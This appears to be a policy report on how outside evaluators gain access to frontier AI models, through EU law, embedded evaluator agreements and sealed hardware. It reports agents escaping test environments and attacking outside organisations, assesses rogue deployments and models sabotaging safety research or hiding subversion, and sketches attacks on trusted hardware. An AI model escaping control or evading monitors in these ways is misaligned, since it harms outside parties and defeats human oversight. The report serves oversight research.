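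Evaluators who use this later access also get some protection when they publish. The company must not retaliate against them if they follow its disclosure policy and avoid certain harmful conduct. The policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. Experts appointed under Article 92 might see much more of the model, but they have no comparable right to publish.

The Code requires "adequate" access for evaluation teams without defining it. It mentions activations and other internals, but only "as appropriate", and companies are to consider the security risks. Some flexibility is reasonable, because some tests need much deeper access than others. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly because "adequate" is undefined. Until the Commission or a court defines it, a company can let evaluators do no more than prompt the model and maintain that this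 is enough. An evaluator who disagrees can complain to the AI Office but has no right under the Code to demand more access.

### Questions after the escapes

Before August, European authorities had to rely on companies to offer access. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the new powers took effect.

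By then two incidents had given the Commission a reason to use them. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). On 9 October it held a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

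Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or an Article 92 evaluation of either company. Insufficient answers would be one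 legal ground for demanding access to the models.

### Whether the law reaches a test that goes wrong

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers the summer's incidents. He says lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to describe an escaped agent as put into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if an escaped model affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both arguments from Euronews and adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

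Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, which has no exception for escapes. The rule about real-world testing probably doesn't help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data outside a laboratory, and nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission could instead focus on models that a company already sells. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would be easier to make if the escaped model were already on the market. But OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

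*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Apollo Research makes a related argument that the Act applies once a company uses a system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. On that view, the exemption ends when a model moves from testing to everyday work. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

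The dispute matters for any enclave that depends on this law, because researchers may most want to study a model before its release. If Scannell is right, the Commission might be able to demand the weights only after the model is in use.

### Could either law open a room with the weights?

The DSA almost certainly couldn't make an AI developer let researchers in to study its weights. It covers data from very large platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. A researcher might argue that the weights of a platform's recommendation system count as data about how the platform works. Even if that argument succeeded, a coordinator would probably require a guarded room only as a condition of access, to keep the data safe. The researcher could not insist on working in the platform's offices.

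The AI Act comes closer, because the July regulation expressly lists weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 is broad enough to include them, so any argument a company could make that the Commission may not add to the article through an implementing regulation looks weak.

Whether evaluators can work on site is less certain. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation gives them a right to enter a building. The DSA expressly lets the Commission inspect a platform's premises, and a developer's lawyers would probably argue that EU lawmakers chose not to include the same power in the AI Act.

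The Commission could argue that it may demand the same access employees have, under conditions it sets. If a company's own staff can study the weights only inside a locked building, evaluators would have to go there to get equal access. No court has ruled on this question. Even if the Commission won, it could not force its way into a building in San Francisco, where US law applies. It would have to rely on fines and the threat of excluding the model from the European market.

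The only room the regulation mentions is at the Commission's premises, where a company's outside lawyers and experts may have to read confidential evidence if the Commission accuses the company of breaking the law. They must keep the evidence from their client, much as lawyers must under an American protective order.

An independent researcher can answer a call for experts and might then see a model's weights. But she can't start an evaluation herself, and the regulation gives her no right to choose the questions or publish her findings.

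## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While officials in Brussels were still sending questions, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to admit some embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. No law required this, so the companies could set the terms. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models, has agreements with both companies. Its reports are the best public record of what evaluators can see inside an AI company and what they can disclose afterwards.

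### A pilot that companies could leave unnoticed

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how quickly the models were improving. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to stop.

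METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which unpublished facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication for information only and had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement because earlier agreements had required it to submit some of its evaluations for approval.

The companies kept a lot of control in other ways. Any of them could silently drop out before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, did badly and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

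METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. That dependence affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solid nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator would probably want them.

METR could still criticize Anthropic openly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic made the argument. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

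### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them employee-level access. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match that access. OpenAI then promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days after Amodei's promise.

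Both companies also made a vaguer promise, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The evaluators soon answered with conditions of their own. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, published an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its main demands:

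- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators in each company, with different perspectives and specialities

Access to the board is the least obvious of these, but evaluators who think managers are ignoring a danger need to be able to tell someone who can overrule them. The letter was also partly a negotiating position, since METR and other coalition members might soon ask the companies for these terms.

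### Negotiating the right to publish

The terms discussed in private were less generous than the pledges. On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the two sides were discussing whether company employees should observe the evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

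Hosts watch visitors in most secure rooms. This monitoring is a bigger problem for embedded evaluators because they also interview staff, and an engineer may say less about a safety failure if a colleague from another department is listening.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

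Another source told Reuters that information a company considers a crucial trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR faced this problem in its next project because the project was about how fast Anthropic's research was progressing.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If each model helps build a better one, the technology could improve faster than anyone can check it. METR published its findings on 5 November.

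METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw. Anthropic shared measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, and the test scores of internal models. It also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

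METR had access to records and people, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could also decline individual requests. This was a deep version of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, and METR did not test the models, even through prompts. Such access suited the question, because prompting a model shows how good it is but not how quickly its developers improved it.

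METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
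|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions varies. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make the later improvement look bigger. METR's team did not all agree on the overall figure.

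METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

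Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those with an answer someone can grade. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the finding carries over to more complicated work.

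### What the visit revealed

METR's access revealed information the public could not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

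Anthropic's public wording was technically consistent with its estimate, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below two. Only someone with the private report could correct that impression.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement was important because the threshold is supposed to alert Anthropic before the risk becomes serious.

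### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in Anthropic's methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

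Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a better reason than embarrassment, and it has some safety value if the worry is that AI development is already too fast. But the public can't use the remaining evidence to choose between 1.4 and 2. METR based its judgement partly on evidence it could not show, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on that judgement more than would be ideal.

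In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The study of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods, and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. A bank's auditor can give a one-line verdict because everyone knows roughly what she checked. METR had to work out what to measure as well as measure it, so other researchers need to see how it got its answer.

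Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but would accept the existing ones if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic and its chosen evaluator see it.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed the work midway through, dropping a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. It could report the cancellation, which is better than having to keep quiet about it, but it could not insist on finishing the check.

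### The terms of 15 October

Three weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic announced terms that sound much more favourable to evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team received company equipment, a workspace, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently inside large banks.

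*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in Japanese, gives the most detailed account of the terms. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, and can require it to remove information only if it falls into one of several categories agreed in advance, such as directly reproduced confidential intellectual property. But Anthropic has the final say on what falls into a category. METR can still tell the public how much access and information it got.

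These terms did not govern the redactions in the November assessment. According to METR's statement, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that document, which is much broader than a right to redact only listed categories. The work had also begun two months before the announcement.

| | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
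| Assessment of 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Terms announced on 15 October | Tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; can redact agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |

It is unclear whether the new terms would have saved much of the missing evidence. Anthropic could plausibly have classified its estimates of progress in its methods as confidential intellectual property, and nobody could have overruled that decision. The category list would help more with material that is merely embarrassing.

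Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models (how their parts fit together) from the six evaluators. It argues that evaluators also work with other companies, that a leak of the architecture would be especially harmful, and that the architecture is rarely relevant to risk. When it is relevant, staff can share it with specific approval. This arrangement is reasonable for a team that reads documents and tests behaviour. But a researcher studying a model's activations usually has to know which part of the model produced them, so she would probably need that approval at the start.

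The team is also separated from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This limits the damage if someone leaks information, but its six members can't ask colleagues outside the team to check a strange result.

Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators get only what they need for a narrow investigation, and Anthropic approves what they publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in agreed categories, but the evaluators can say publicly whether they thought a redaction was justified. The third level, which METR has, gives employee-like access and similar publication rights.

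Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR. In July, the biosecurity research group SecureBio published a trial review of the chemical and biological risks covered in Anthropic's February report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. SecureBio agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons was very small but not negligible. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

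### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR's review of 20 October shows that a company may not use all the control its contract gives it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR engaged the three reviewers under the older arrangement, and they saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

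In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They did not trust the company's methods to detect a high risk if there were one. They also found that one incident was of a type Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on the whole argument.

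The private version of the report gave examples of worrying behaviour and described how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading it, the reviewers thought models were more likely to sabotage safety research, and the monitoring was weaker, than the public information suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of the information it had left out of the public report.

Anthropic left a critical review unchanged when it had the strongest rights, but removed most of the key evidence from a later one when it could redact only non-public information. This was probably because the reviews covered different subjects. The October review was a short critique of an existing document and revealed few secrets, while the later one contained evidence about how quickly Anthropic improves its models, which is useful to competitors. A research enclave should likewise expect evidence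 that a model deceives people to usually be easier to publish than findings about how its developer trained it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Apollo Research argues that tests on a model's final checkpoint, the version its developer is about to release, come too late. By then, training may have taught the model to behave well only during tests, and the evaluator sees the result without the steps that led to it. The developer's staff may also have been using the model for weeks. An evaluator who can examine earlier checkpoints has a better chance of finding when a bad behavior appeared and which part of the training encouraged it, while the developer can still address it.

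On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include checkpoints, source code, data from training and testing, monitoring systems, and conversations with the staff responsible.

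Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly act against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. The team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

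For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of changes it made during training. Apollo will also get the computing power and tools to run its own tests. This access fits the first claim well because the team can check whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people by looking at what the model was doing when it earned its rewards. If the team could test only the finished model, it would have to guess.

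METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. METR can sample relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts, including any that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run, but the assessment covers only that run, so METR may need a new agreement to trace a problem that probably began in an earlier model. In a second assessment, METR will test OpenAI's monitoring systems, as it has done before.

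Goodfire will examine the models most deeply, using its own software to analyse their internals. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. This is a notable step because Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI reportedly once considered buying Goodfire.

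The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a non-profit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets terms for all four. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Apollo plans two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. METR has a similar right at Anthropic to report on redactions. In both cases, readers will learn that something is missing but may be unable to do anything about it.

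### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo's agreement doesn't let it publish a claim from an interview on the interviewee's word alone. Either OpenAI must formally attest that the claim is true, or Apollo must establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says her group switched off a safety check for a week to meet a deadline, Apollo might look for confirmation in the records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

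The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees sometimes repeat rumours or misunderstand work outside their own team, and a report that treated every remark as fact would be unfair. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to surprise it. Apollo's best protection is its access to other evidence. If an engineer tells the team where to look and the records confirm her account, Apollo doesn't need OpenAI to attest to it.

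This works only if engineers are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made them less willing. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

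The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared or what OpenAI's policies said about it, so they can't judge who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an engineer who doesn't know exactly what they are allowed to share might decide to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The open letter in September asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but the employees who talk to them have more to lose. An agreement for an enclave should therefore state in writing what staff may discuss with visitors and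 promise not to punish them for discussing it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Altman promised employee-level access, but OpenAI now offers evaluators some of the resources its researchers have, for agreed assessments. The company presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that they may satisfy the accord and hopes they are a step towards the stronger pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

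The complaint about the wording seems right. Someone with an employee's access can notice something odd in one project and follow it into another. METR's team can look only at the training run covered by its agreement, and Apollo will see models and checkpoints that OpenAI has selected. They may never learn of a problem if the evidence for it is somewhere else.

In other respects, OpenAI offers deeper access than METR had for its November assessment at Anthropic. Apollo can run its own tests on unreleased models, and Goodfire can study their internals. Anthropic's newer terms give METR a broader view of the company but exclude the architecture by default. Neither company has offered an outsider both unrestricted access to a model and the freedom to publish any findings.

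The results would be hard to compare even with full access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. If METR finds a serious problem in one company's model and Apollo finds none in another's, the models may differ, or the evaluators may have looked for different things.

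For now, each company can also decide whether to renew an evaluator's access, and METR has said that criticising redactions could affect its own access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December how governments could help fund evaluators, get them access and keep them independent.

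## Sealed hardware as an alternative to a guarded room

Anthropic and OpenAI had to trust embedded evaluators with their secrets, and the evaluators had to trust the companies in return. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, or the company could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current outside evaluation methods are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets. A guarded room doesn't protect those secrets if the developer owns the computers and watches the visitors.

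A trusted execution environment (TEE) replaces some of this trust with hardware. It is a part of a processor that keeps code and data sealed even from the server's operating system and owner. Whoever runs an ordinary server, by contrast, can read everything in its memory. Engineers often call a TEE a secure enclave, but people can use it from anywhere, unlike a guarded room.

### Running a test that neither side can read in full

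Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions about making poisons, and a developer has a secret model. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried out a way to bring the two together with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

1. Each side keeps its secret on its own server and shares a mock version, an invented file in the same format.
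2. The auditor writes a test program using the mock files. She submits it with rules about what goes in, what comes out and how it runs.
3. Both organisations read the program and its rules, and approve or refuse them.
4. The hardware signs a record of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the test program, with a key built into the chip. This is remote attestation. A separate service checks the signature, and each side checks that the software is what it approved.
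5. Each side sends its secret to the TEE over an encrypted channel, and the program puts the questions to the model.
6. The results go only to the people the rules allow. The TEE then shuts down and erases everything else.

If the developer secretly added a line to the program to save the auditor's questions, the record would change, and the auditor could refuse to send them.

The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the Institute's secret questions. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a real developer would probably want to hide.

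In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. The test involved several outside organisations and a closed Gemini model, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with unpublished prompts. They couldn't see its weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

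This was an advance in protecting test questions, but the evaluators still had only black-box access. Flash-Lite was also a lightweight model from 2025, so Google risked much less than it would have with its best model.

### What each side still has to trust

Attestation proves which program ran, but the developer and the auditor still have to read that program carefully. The developer must look for code that would hide weights among the results, and the auditor for code that would send her questions elsewhere. Both also have to trust the chip makers and whoever checks the signatures. In the 2024 pilot, NVIDIA and Microsoft checked them. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run a checking service, but the two sides would still have to trust the one they chose.

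The auditor also has to show the developer her program. She can hide her questions because they are data, but the developer can read any method she has written into the code.

Attestation also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model. A hash can show that two tests used the same weights, but not that customers are served those weights. The inspectors in Banbury had the same problem. The developer would have to run the public service in attested hardware too, or prove in some other way that its answers come from the tested weights.

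Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that this method depends on particular GPUs (the processors that do most AI calculations) and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a second approach for chips without direct support, which connects a sealed part of the main processor to the AI chip. Both sides must then trust an additional component.

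### Measuring a model's internals

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a way for auditors to measure a model's internals inside a TEE. Alejandro Tlaie, who co-wrote the paper that defined access levels AL1 to AL3, leads the work. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already examined how outsiders could safely study more than a model's answers in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

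McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design on the website of Tinfoil, the company that provided the platform. Tinfoil therefore has an interest in the design looking practical. It offers four kinds of measurement:

- Activation capture copies out the model's activations.
- Representation steering alters some activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.
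- Expert-routing analysis records which parts of the model handle each fragment of text, in models that use only some of their parts at a time.
- Input gradients show how much a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the answer.

The weights stay inside the TEE, and the system limits and monitors the data that leaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma call this grey-box testing, though access to activations is rated AL3 on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

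Pour Demain tested the design on GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the model's internals with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Sealing the hardware added 33–38% to the running time when reading internals, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use.

The difference comes from how the tool copies activations. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each new fragment of text, so the main processor sends it only one instruction. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it turns replay off. The main processor then has to send hundreds of instructions for each fragment, and encryption slows every exchange between the two processors.

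| Setup | Not sealed | Sealed | Added by sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no research tool | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Recording off, no research tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| Recording off, with research tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

These timings seem to come from another model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma give separate figures for GLM-5.1 of about 7% in the first setup and 33% in the last. Turning the recording off slows the model much more than sealing does. The model runs about 3.5 times slower even on unsealed hardware, so a researcher using this tool in a guarded room would have the same slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version of the tool could turn the recording off only for the layers under study.

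The trial shows that existing research software can run on a very large model in sealed hardware with tolerable overhead. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer had to trust the system with a secret. The TEE also can't make the measurements safe to release, since someone with enough activations can still work out the weights.

### Attacks on the chip

Trask and colleagues mention several kinds of attack on earlier sealed hardware. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. In a fault attack, someone disturbs the processor so that it makes errors that reveal secrets. Trask and colleagues think dealing with these weaknesses helped the technology mature, but sealed GPUs are newer. They also warn that a model spread over many GPUs could leak information through the timing of messages between the GPUs.

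Attackers with physical access to the machine are harder to stop. In 2025 university researchers showed that a cheap device placed between a processor and its memory could recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations. Anyone with one of these signing keys could make an unsealed machine look sealed. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand this kind of attack. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 GPU is meant to stop, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

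That position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is much less reassuring when an auditor is testing a developer's model on the developer's own machines, because the developer then has both physical access and a reason to want the auditor's test questions.

### Why the chip still needs a locked door

A guarded room can provide the physical protection that the chip makers don't promise, because locks, cameras and guards make it hard to attach a device to the server. The TEE protects against threats that guards can't see, such as an administrator who reads the auditor's questions remotely or a company that swaps the model between two tests. It also prevents a visitor who gets past the guards with a USB stick from simply copying the weights from the server's memory.

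Sealed hardware works only if neither side can access the machine alone. If the developer has the only key, it can attack the hardware to get the auditor's questions, and an auditor with the only key could do the same to get the model's weights. It would be better to have an independent party host the machine, or to keep it in a cabinet that opens only when both sides are present.

### Proving which model answered

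Cryptography lets users check where an answer came from without trusting a chip maker. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether the model they asked for wrote the reply, because a routing service may have substituted a cheaper one.

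With FlashProve, a provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one exact set of weights. For each reply, the provider can then produce a proof that the reply came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, and it reveals nothing about the weights. If evaluators had studied a model with the same commitment, customers could confirm that they were getting that model.

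*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives measurements for Llama 4 Maverick. This public model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a fragment of text), so proofs require less computation.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
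| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Storing a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

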